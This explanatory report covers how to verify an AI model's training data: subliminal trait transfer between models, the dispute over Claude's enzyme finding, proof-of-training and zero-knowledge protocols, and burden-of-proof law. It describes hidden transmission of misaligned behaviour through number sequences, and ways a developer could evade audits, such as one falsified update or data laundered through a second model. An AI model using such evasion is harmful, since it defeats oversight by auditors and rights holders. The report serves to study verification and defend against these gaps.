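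Indirect exposure through another model is harder to trace. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out replies that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was the same model, GPT-4.1 nano, without the prompt about owls. It named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. Training on numbers from a teacher with no such prompt did not have this effect.

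The same paper reports a more worrying case, in which fine-tuning a teacher to write insecure code had made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Students trained on its filtered number sequences gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 percent for the control models. A search of the students' training data would have found only lists of numbers.

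The experiments have limits that matter for an audit. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that one small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher, but the proof assumes that both start from the same weights. The numbers carried only a simple preference or tendency, such as a liking for owls, which takes very little information. None of the experiments transferred the contents of a document, and a 400-page report contains far more information than a simple preference.

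Subliminal learning is a reason to distrust the broad claim that nothing one model learned from the report could have affected another. This matters most when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a closely related one. It is not a reason to doubt the narrower finding that the report's text was excluded from the training data.

Training records also can't show what a model read at run time. That requires logs of its prompts and tool use. Finding a text in the corpus doesn't show that it influenced a particular answer, and the OLMoTrace paper warns against assuming that a matching document caused the model's output. To test for influence directly, the developer would have to retrain the model without the text and compare many answers from both versions. This is expensive, and random variation between training runs could easily produce larger differences than removing one document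 would.

### The dispute over Claude's enzyme finding

These issues all came up in September 2026, when a biologist suggested that his unpublished research might have contributed to a discovery by Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on September 23, announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which write DNA from an RNA template. In certain viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes is next to a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

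About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic presents the row of repeats and a partner protein beside it as new, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

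Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that Claude's finding matched his team's work on the same enzymes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes his comments to The New York Times. His team had studied the enzymes since finding them in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, but had not published the results. By his account, the team had known about the repeats for more than a year and regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later versions of the model.

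Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) carries an Anadolu Agency interview in which Mestre added that extensions gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files in Google Drive and messages in Slack. He stressed that the overlap involved the same genes in the same viruses, not just similar protein families. He said he could not tell whether his unpublished work had helped Claude reach its result. Hunt's CNN article, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), quotes him as calling Claude's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

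Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", its name for the enzymes and their repeats. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts.

### What the outputs can settle

Anyone who looks closely enough at the same viral DNA can see the same repeats, so the match between the two findings is not strong evidence that Claude trained on Mestre's chats. According to Bot Mutiny, Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that many researchers in the field knew about these systems. Asking how likely Claude was to match this one team is also misleading, because many laboratories study reverse transcriptases, and if another group had been working on the same system, it might have come forward instead.

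The agents' own records are more informative. Recul reports that one agent described the DNA beside the gene as "spectacular" and wrote that it could see a repeat array "by eye". We would expect these notes if the agent noticed the pattern in the data it was reading. But they don't rule out an influence from training, because a model that had learned that such enzymes have interesting neighbors might look there more often without writing down why.

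Stronger evidence would have to involve details that the biology doesn't determine. If Claude had reproduced several sentences from a draft of Mestre's dissertation, or repeated an error from his notes, independent discovery would be a poor explanation. The nickname "jumbotrons" is weaker evidence because it is a fairly guessable pun for something found in jumbo phages. Newspapers have now printed it too, so a test of whether Claude knew the name from Mestre's chats would need to use the version of Claude used in the search, with web access turned off.

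### The version, its dates and the terms of use

A date argument depends on when training ended for the version of Claude that the agents used. If it ended before anyone on Mestre's team first mentioned the repeats to Claude, the team's chats about them could not have contributed to the discovery through training. The team knew of the repeats by about September 2025 and had encountered the enzymes three years before that. Anthropic formed its biology group in spring 2026. If the version's training ended in 2026, dates can't show whether the chats contributed. The team could narrow this down by finding the earliest conversation that mentions the repeats, which should be easy because chats have dates.

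The terms that applied to the chats depend on the date and the type of account. According to Recul, Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzymes on a private Claude account. If this was an ordinary consumer account, the rules changed while he was using it. Until 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats unless they sent feedback or otherwise gave permission. In August of that year, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* introduced a setting that allows training on new and resumed chats. Existing users had until October 8 to choose, and the setting was on by default in the window that asked them to accept the new terms. Company and university accounts had separate terms that did not include this change.

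A conversation about the repeats from summer 2025 could therefore have been excluded from training when Mestre wrote it and become eligible later, if he left the setting on and returned to the same chat. The Google Drive and Slack connections are a less likely route, because Anthropic's help pages said it did not train on raw content from connected services, although text copied into a conversation could be included. Mestre told Anadolu Agency that companies should ask for explicit consent instead of relying on unclear defaults, and should clearly separate the data a model reads at run time from the data it trains on. Either change would make his own case easier to resolve.

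Anthropic's broad denial is hard to reconcile with its other disclosures. Its public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists chats from users who allowed training or sent feedback as a source of training data. Both statements could be true if the agents used a version that was not trained on chats, or if the denial covered only the training done by Anthropic's biologists. In the second case, a general training run could still have included chats that the biologists never saw. Anthropic describes a single team that handles everything from training Claude in biology to laboratory experiments, so the audit should cover both that team's training data and the general corpus.

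### What an audit could add

If the version the agents used was trained on no user chats, the auditor could confirm this by showing that no stage of its training, or of the training of the earlier models it was built from, took data from the system that stores those chats. This is much easier than searching for Mestre's work because it requires only a complete list of data sources. If the version was trained on some chats, the auditor would check the settings on every account Mestre's team used and then search the exported conversations.

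Mestre's prose, code and file names would be better search terms than his DNA sequences. The sequences are long and exact, which makes them easy to search for, but they come from public databases, so finding one in the corpus would not be evidence that it contains his chats. Anthropic could find the chats through his account, but to search for copies elsewhere, the auditor would need the drafts themselves, and a scientist in a dispute over priority might not want to give those to the company.

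Finding one of his conversations in a batch used for training would prove inclusion and show that Anthropic's denial was wrong for that version of the model, but it would not show that the conversation led to the discovery. A few chats seen once among trillions of tokens usually have little effect on a model, although the same chats could matter much more in a small fine-tuning set. Anthropic could train a second model without his conversations and repeat the search, but one repetition would prove little, because 950 agents might find different things each time.

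The records of the agents' search would be easier to examine and perhaps more useful. They should include the initial prompt, the database and everything the agents opened over 21 hours. If none of the agents opened Mestre's files, the auditor could rule out run-time access, which no search of the training corpus could do. The auditor would also want to know whether any of the scientists who set up the search had heard about the enzymes from colleagues or at a conference.

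Those records would also test Mestre's preferred explanation. He told Anadolu Agency that the agents had a narrow biological problem and a dataset that experts had prepared in advance. Anthropic's technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, says that the search ran "without human intervention" until the agents delivered their written reports, after which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Both descriptions can be accurate, because experts who know that unusual reverse transcriptases are worth studying can choose the enzyme family and the database, and agents can then find the repeats without further help. In that case, the two findings would match because biologists with similar training had directed Claude and the Copenhagen team to the same area of biology, even if none of Mestre's chats had entered the corpus.

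## Proving a training record to an outsider

Suppose Anthropic audited the version of Claude behind the enzyme finding and found none of Mestre's chats in its training data. Mestre would still have to take the company's word for it. The logs, the index and the list of sources would all be Anthropic's, and an employee who wanted to hide a source could leave it off the list. To convince him, the company would have to tie its records to the model's weights in a way it could not fake.

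Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, named this problem proof of training data. They define it as a protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data that produced a given set of weights. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

1. If the trainer reports the true dataset, the verifier accepts the report with high probability.
2. If the trainer reports any other dataset, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever false records the trainer can feasibly construct.

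Choi and colleagues could not prove that their protocol meets the second condition, so they tested it against known ways of cheating. A government could instead repeat every developer's whole training run and compare the weights, but it would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Hardware noise would also make the weights differ slightly, even if the developer had reported the run honestly.

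### Checking a record without repeating the run

In the protocol, the trainer gives the verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments. To check a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the data listed for it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for hardware noise. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already described these spot re-runs and warned that trainers would be reluctant to reveal their data and weights.

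The trainer also has to fix the randomness in advance. A random seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, and the trainer computes it from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

The trainer sets the data order with a seed computed as a cryptographic hash of the documents and a short number, which can be varied to run several experiments on the same data. If the trainer later changes a single character in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the new order no longer matches the checkpoints. Researchers disagree about how far different training histories can account for the same weights, so it helps to leave the trainer few choices.

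A seed also makes it harder to hide an earlier stage of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on privately scraped data, then on an approved dataset, and reports only the second stage. The reported run would not begin from the random weights that the seed produces. But the seed doesn't stop a developer from adding undeclared batches between the declared ones.

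The last part of the protocol relies on a finding by Choi and colleagues that a model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on. They measured this by subtracting the model's loss on a text from its average loss on held-out texts. On average, this difference peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the text, then gradually shrank. A verifier can therefore check every segment without retraining, by testing whether the difference for the segment's listed data peaks at the checkpoint right after that segment.

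The main experiment used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since found that models with up to 12 billion parameters retain a trace of their training order. It tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. All but six predicted text from later in the base model's training better than text from earlier, with p-values of roughly 1 in 100 million or less.

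The new tests by Choi and colleagues cost as little as 1.3 percent of the original training compute. The verifier measures loss on four samples, each equal to 1 percent of the data, and measuring loss takes about a third as much computation as training:

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

Re-running segments costs extra. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each re-run would add more than 5 percent.

The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the trainer can't compute a seed from data that doesn't exist until the model generates it. It wouldn't cover K2-Horizon's specialist models, for example. The verifier also needs access to confidential data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could hand over only hashes and keep the files on a secure cluster, where the verifier would run the checks. Code that both sides can inspect could make this arrangement easier to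 trust. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such code, according to an article in Lawfare.

### Listing unused data and leaving out used data

A trainer can lie by listing data it never used or by leaving out data it did use, and one of these lies is easier to catch than the other. A company might list unused data to exaggerate its safety training, or leave out data to hide its use of a pirated library.

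To simulate the first lie, Choi and colleagues skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data listed for a segment. Skipped texts don't show the usual jump in memorization, so the verifier can estimate the largest share the trainer could have skipped. Computed from 1 percent of the data, this estimate consistently distinguished an honest segment from one with even a small part missing. The verifier could then confirm any suspicion by re-running the segment.

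To simulate the second lie, the researchers added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment without declaring it. The memorization test did not detect the addition, because the model had trained on every declared text and the verifier could not test undeclared ones. But the extra training moved the weights unusually far between checkpoints. Adding only 5 percent more data had a similar effect when the added data was computer code instead of ordinary web text. A verifier could spot the unusual movement and re-run the segment.

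Smaller additions are much harder to detect. A segment in this experiment contained about 490 million tokens, so the engineering report, at about 200,000 tokens, would have added only 0.04 percent, compared with the 5 percent added as code. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, and that the method therefore "cannot yet detect copyright violations". More generally, they write that any verifier who uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points.

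The exclusion of a small dataset is therefore the hardest claim to verify this way. To prove that it trained on the report, a developer can point to the segment that contains the report, and the verifier can re-run that segment and use the low-compute tests to link it to the final model. No single segment can prove that the developer did not train on the report, because an undeclared copy could be anywhere in the run.

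The report's owner could improve the odds by giving the verifier a copy. The verifier could then measure the loss on the report at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop. Comparing the same text across checkpoints controls for its difficulty, but training on other engineering reports could also lower the loss, as Banaei and colleagues found with scientific papers. Finding no drop would be only some evidence that the report was not in the training data.

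### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a stricter record. Each time training changes the weights, the software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the data. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so the trainer cannot alter an entry later without breaking the chain. Once the trainer has committed to the result of an update, a random draw decides whether to re-run it, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates will be safe to falsify.

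In experiments on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system re-ran 1 percent of training updates. Training the largest model took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. The system detected added, removed and swapped data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. In the same comparison, the 2023 statistical tests could not reliably detect additions.

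The results are less reassuring for a small dataset. If the software re-runs 1 percent of updates, the chance of catching a trainer who falsifies k of them is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 63 percent for 100 updates and 99 percent for about 460, but only 1 percent for a single update. In the GPT-2 experiment, each update used about 490,000 tokens, enough to hold the entire engineering report twice. A developer could therefore train on the whole report in one falsified update and have a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. Re-running every update would close this gap, but it would roughly double the cost of training.

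The record also contains a hash of every fixed-length run of tokens in the declared data, so a verifier can check whether the developer declared a passage, but only by exact match. The practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machines and signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. An outsider who doubts that assumption would have little reason to trust the record.

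### Proving that an item is not on a list

Cryptography offers a neat way to prove that something is missing from a list without publishing the list. Suppose that a corpus has four documents, and that their fingerprints are 12, 31, 58 and 90. The developer sorts the fingerprints and hashes them in pairs:

a = H(12, 31)

b = H(58, 90)

root = H(a, b)

The developer then publishes only the root, which commits the developer to the whole list, just as publishing a hash of a weights file commits the developer to those weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how a trainer could sign such a root to commit to its data and training steps.

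To prove that 31 is on the list, the developer reveals 31, its partner 12, and b. Anyone can recompute the root from these and check that it matches. To prove that 40 is not on the list, the developer shows that 31 and 58 are the second and third entries. Because the list is sorted, 40 would have to come between them, but they are adjacent. For a fingerprint below 12 or above 90, the developer shows the first or the last entry instead.

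With four entries, this reveals the whole list. But for a billion documents, proving the position of one entry takes about 30 hashes, so a proof of absence, which locates two neighboring entries, takes about 60 and fits in 2 kilobytes. The verifier also needs proof that the list is sorted. If the developer had committed to 12, 31, 58, 90, 40, then 31 and 58 would still be neighbors, and the proof that 40 is absent would pass even though 40 is on the list.

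Once the list is fixed, proving that the report is absent is almost as easy as proving that it is present. But the proof of absence only shows that no document with exactly the same bytes as the report is on the list. A copy with one comma changed would have a different fingerprint, so it could be on the list even if the report isn't. The proof also doesn't show that the list contains everything the model trained on. A developer could prove that the report is missing from a list of a billion documents, and still train the model on the report along with those documents.

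A developer who proves that a record is missing from a list of training data also has to prove that the weights came from the listed data alone. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) combines the two proofs for companies that must delete a user's data on request. The method uses chains of hashes instead of a sorted list, and was tested on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks. The company has to account for every later update, or it could delete a record and then quietly put it back. It could still add the same text under a different identifier. The paper leaves this problem open, partly because an honest user might submit the same text.

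### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one in which a developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing else about the model or the dataset. The usual approach is to write each training step as a huge set of equations, then prove that the developer knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

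If a proof covers every update, the developer can't hide a file in a batch that the auditor didn't check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, the proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the trainer swaps in a sample from outside the permitted data. Combined with a sorted list, such a proof is the closest thing to a cryptographic proof that a model did not train on a file.

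The difficulty is cost. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report figures for several systems, including these three:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes for the whole run, plus an hour of preparation |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per update |
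| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models, fine-tuning only | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes per update |

VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long to prove an update as to perform it. Each proof takes about 250 seconds for the largest model, so proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would take nearly three days on a single processor. The sizes in the table also overstate the progress, because VeriLoRA keeps the original model fixed and trains only a small set of additional weights. Its proof therefore covers none of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

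Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a model's loss on a text instead of how the model was trained. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. From measurements of the main operations, the researchers estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second.

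This could help rights holders, who often can't get token probabilities from closed models. The owner of the engineering report could get a trustworthy loss for each page without seeing the weights, and the developer could not adjust the model after learning which pages she chose. But she would then face the usual problems of membership inference.

### A design for the largest models

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that proving a full training run with existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. They argue that this high cost comes from how researchers have built these proofs. Existing systems also convert a model's numbers to a simpler form first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the processors performed.

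In their design, the trainer publishes hashes of its dataset, starting weights and training procedure before the run, then hashes selected intermediate results during it. An auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer proves that the declared data and procedure produced the recorded results. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the processors would have to perform every calculation in an exactly repeatable order. The system has not been built. They list thirteen open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years.

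The hashes alone would not convince an outsider, because the trainer produces all of them and could create a consistent record of a training run that never happened. The design therefore adds an independent source of evidence, such as an auditor-owned device that records traffic between the trainer's computers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies mainly on such devices, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if the proofs mature.

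The design would also hide the model's architecture from the auditor. This matters commercially because earlier proofs of training typically reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

However, the design has the same weakness as other spot checks when used to prove exclusion. The auditor could confirm that the report is not in the committed dataset, but would verify only a sample of the training steps, so one falsified step would probably go unnoticed. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include many of the largest current models.

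### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip runs the training code in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the code and data it used. Attestation is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip performs the ordinary calculation without proving each step. In principle, it could also cover every update. The chip could hash each file it read, and the developer could use the signed list to prove that the report was not among them.

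Xia and colleagues note that the outsider then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area. That may be acceptable to a company choosing a model, but less so to a government checking a foreign rival. Peigné and colleagues raise this objection to using the method in international agreements, since only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. They also expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years to reach regulators. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measured cost for attesting a large training run.

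*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists other hardware options, including chips that monitor memory traffic and tamper-proof enclosures for processors. It leaves aside computers that a developer never declares. If the record covers the whole run from random starting weights to the released model, those computers can't have trained the model directly, but they could have produced some of its data. A developer could secretly train a second model on the engineering report, have it write articles about bridge failures, and put the articles in the declared dataset. The attestation would be genuine and the report would be missing from the list, but the released model would have learned the report's contents from the articles.

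## Who has to prove it in court and under disclosure laws

No developer of a large model can yet prove to an outsider everything the model was trained on, so judges have to decide disputes on weaker evidence. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be.

In most civil cases, the claimant has the burden of proof. A novelist who sues a developer for training a model on her book has to show that it did so, usually without access to its files. If she can't, she loses, even if the developer did use the book. The developer may be able to show from its records that it didn't, but it can win without searching them, so a judgment in its favor doesn't mean the court found that the book was absent from the training data.

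### What "more likely than not" requires

In American and English civil courts, a claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, meaning that its probability is above 50 percent. If p is the probability of inclusion before a test, a flag is enough only when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the test flags models that trained on the data than models that did not. The weak test described earlier has a ratio of 2, so a flag is enough for the claimant to win if the judge starts with even odds. If the judge starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the model trained on the data, the ratio has to exceed 4, and the same flag raises that probability only to 33 percent. Even the twin-model test by Banaei and colleagues, with one threshold for all kinds of text, would raise it only to 49 percent.

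When a test flags a text as training data, the conclusion depends heavily on how likely it already was that the model had trained on that text. This starting probability has to come from ordinary evidence, such as how many websites copied the text or whether the developer's crawler visited them. The starting probability hardly matters when the model reproduces a long passage word for word, because that is much stronger evidence than a test flag.

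German and French courts instead require the evidence to convince the judge, which is formally a stricter test. A probability of 51 percent would not normally meet it.

### Reproduced lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German music rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, and the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favor on November 11, 2025. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. The court said in its press release that the texts were too long and complex for chance to explain the match, which is the same reasoning used to treat extraction as evidence.

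The court also treated it as established that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, so the harder question was what the model contained. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the judges counted both memorization inside the model and the output itself as reproductions under copyright law. They accepted that Germany's text and data mining exception covers copies made while assembling a training corpus, but held that it does not cover the training itself. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* adds that the court granted an injunction, ordered disclosure and left damages for later. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

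The ruling helps owners of texts that a model can recite, but models can't recite most texts. In Kadrey v. Meta, an American case, an expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than about fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Cooper and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. The plaintiffs would probably have failed if they had needed Llama's outputs to prove that Meta trained on their books. But Meta did not dispute that it had, and the court considered the outputs only when assessing harm to the market for the books.

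### Searching OpenAI's training data

A claimant who can't prove from a model's outputs that it was trained on their data can ask the court for access to the training data. In the United States, this happens during discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. After The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which lawyers and experts for the Times and the Daily News could search its training data.

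In a letter to the court in November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers said their side had spent more than 150 hours searching that month. On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results that the newspapers had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not its folder structure or file names. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, but that they had to redo a week's work. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had caused the problem by asking for a change to the machine's configuration, and that there was no reason to think any files had been lost.

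The file names mattered because finding an article in OpenAI's storage shows only that the company had a copy. To prove that a particular model trained on it, the newspapers had to connect the copy to a dataset and the dataset to a model. Their lawyers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to do that search with its own tools. This is probably true, but the newspapers would then have to trust a search run by the defendant, which inspection is supposed to make unnecessary.

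Inspection also can't recover data that a developer no longer has. In a related case brought by authors, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had stopped using two book datasets, Books1 and Books2, in late 2021 and deleted them around mid-2022. Other documents may show what such datasets contained, but nobody can search the deleted files for a particular novel.

### California's disclosure law

Disclosure laws could help a claimant before a lawsuit begins. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston compares what Anthropic published with several of the law's requirements, which include disclosing the datasets' sources or owners, the types and number of data points, the collection period, and when the developer first used each dataset.

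The collection period could be the most useful item. If a developer stated that it finished collecting every dataset in January 2025, that would rule out an article first written that March. The date of first use is less helpful, because a developer can keep adding to a dataset after first using it.

In practice, the published answers are too vague for this. Anthropic wrote that the collection period for public data varies by model and appears in each model's system card, but Johnston found no such period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. For purchased data, user contributions and data generated internally, the company said collection is "ongoing". It gave no dates of first use. It described its datasets as containing "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers too low by a factor of at least 10,000.

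Johnston finds the disclosures by OpenAI and xAI similarly vague, and reports that xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech. Anthropic's disclosure also doesn't mention the pirated book collections that litigation had exposed, including Books3 and LibGen. So far, court proceedings have revealed much more about particular datasets than the disclosure law has.

### The EU's public summary

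The EU's public summary is more specific. It should name the crawlers a developer used, the period over which they collected data, and the top 10 percent of domains scraped, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

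A domain list cannot settle whether a developer used a particular dataset. Any given article from a listed newspaper website is more likely to have been in the corpus, but the developer may have filtered it out. A website missing from the list could still be among the other 90 percent of domains. The list could, however, raise a judge's starting probability enough for other evidence to matter.

The collection dates could settle some disputes about new material, but only if they cover every source, including licensed archives and users' chats.

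The Commission also recommends that developers give rights holders, on request, more information about their use of works found on particular domains. This would be far more useful to a website's owner than the public summary, but developers don't have to provide it.

### Proposals to presume use

Some legislators want to shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a rebuttable presumption of use, a court assumes the developer used a work unless the developer shows that it did not.

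The French version is the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), which senators passed unanimously on April 8. In civil cases, a court would presume that a provider used a protected work if one piece of evidence made this plausible. The evidence could come from the system's development, deployment or output. The rule would also apply to cases already under way.

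The Conseil d'État advises the French government and parliament on legislation. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) gives examples of evidence that could support a presumption that a developer used a work, including a system's replies, technical reports, scientific articles, and facts that emerge from discovery in foreign courts. A French author could therefore rely on documents that American newspapers obtained from OpenAI. The presumption would cover only use, so a developer could still argue that the use was legal.

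The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes a different trigger for the presumption. It passed on March 10, 2026, by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). The presumption would apply when a developer has not fully met the resolution's proposed transparency duties, which include providing an itemized list of every copyrighted work used. A developer with no such list would face the presumption even if the claimant had no evidence from the model.

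A list of the copyrighted works used in training would be enormous, because copyright arises automatically and covers much of the ordinary text on the web. Like any training record, the list would have to be complete to prove that a work was not used.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The Parliament's resolution is not binding, and the Commission did not commit to a presumption in its reply. It promised only to explore "complementary mechanisms" for getting information to rights holders.

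In France, the National Assembly's cultural affairs committee approved the Senate's text of the Darcos bill unchanged, but more than a hundred amendments kept it from reaching the full chamber in June, according to Electron Libre's *Darcos Bill*. Burnod (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the committee voted for a compromise amendment on November 18. The next day, deputies ran out of time before they reached the bill, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

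### Whether the burden would be fair

The best argument for a presumption is that developers have the evidence. The Conseil d'État notes that only the provider has the relevant data and methods, which may also be trade secrets, and concludes that the bill would reduce the imbalance between the two sides. A presumption would also give developers a reason to keep good records. Under the ordinary rule, a developer that has lost or deleted its files may benefit because the claimant has less evidence to find.

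Alexandre Rudoni, of the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the bill would require developers to prove a negative, which he considers impossible, by showing that a work was not used "among billions of parameters". This misdescribes the task, because a developer would search its training data, not the model's parameters.

His objection is much stronger when the records are incomplete. Its strength also depends on the standard of proof, since a developer doesn't have to rule out every possibility. In the earlier example of a search with a 3 percent chance of an unindexed source, a clean result lowered the probability of inclusion from 90 to 21 percent, assuming the developer had used either all 100 documents or none. If the developer had used either one document or none, and the search finds each document 90 percent of the time,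 the probability falls only to 53 percent. An honest search that found nothing would then still fail to show that exclusion was more likely than not. A search that found each document 99 percent of the time would lower the probability to 26 percent.

Rudoni also points out that a claimant can already ask a French court to appoint an expert, so an investigation doesn't require a presumption. That is a fair point when the files exist, but the presumption matters most when they are missing, because it makes their absence count against the developer.

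The low threshold for triggering the presumption is a more serious problem. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026), proposed by a deputy, would require several serious and consistent pieces of evidence instead of one. The risk of false positives supports some change of this kind. An owner who tested 1,000 works that a developer had never used, with a false positive rate of 5 percent, could expect about 50 false flags. If a judge accepted each flag as making use plausible, the developer would have to disprove 50 claims.

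Another deputy's proposal, *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), would have exempted developers who comply with the EU's existing transparency rules from the presumption, but the committee rejected it. Those rules don't require a list of works, so the exemption could have left a novelist with neither the presumption nor the information she needed.

### Which developers could meet it

If a model's weights were final before a work existed, dates would be enough for the developer to prove that the model never saw the work. OpenAI could rely on dates for gpt-oss-120b, for example, if a songwriter sued over a song written in October 2026. The developer of a hosted model would need reliable records of which version was running and when its training ended.

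Even then, dates would rebut only a claim about training. The French bill also covers use during deployment, and the European Parliament's proposal explicitly includes text that a system retrieves while answering. A model trained before the song came out could still find the lyrics through a web search, so the developer would also need the model's search logs.

For older works, the subject of most disputes, a developer would have to rely on its training record. The Allen Institute for AI could let a claimant search Olmo 3's published data. A closed developer with complete records could let a court-appointed expert search them in confidence. A developer that deleted datasets, or trained on text from another company's model, might be unable to meet the burden of proof even if it had never used the work.

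Companies that build products on someone else's model would be in the weakest position, because they may have no training records. The French presumption would apply to them too. The Conseil d'État says they could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability, but this would help little if the developer had gone out of business.
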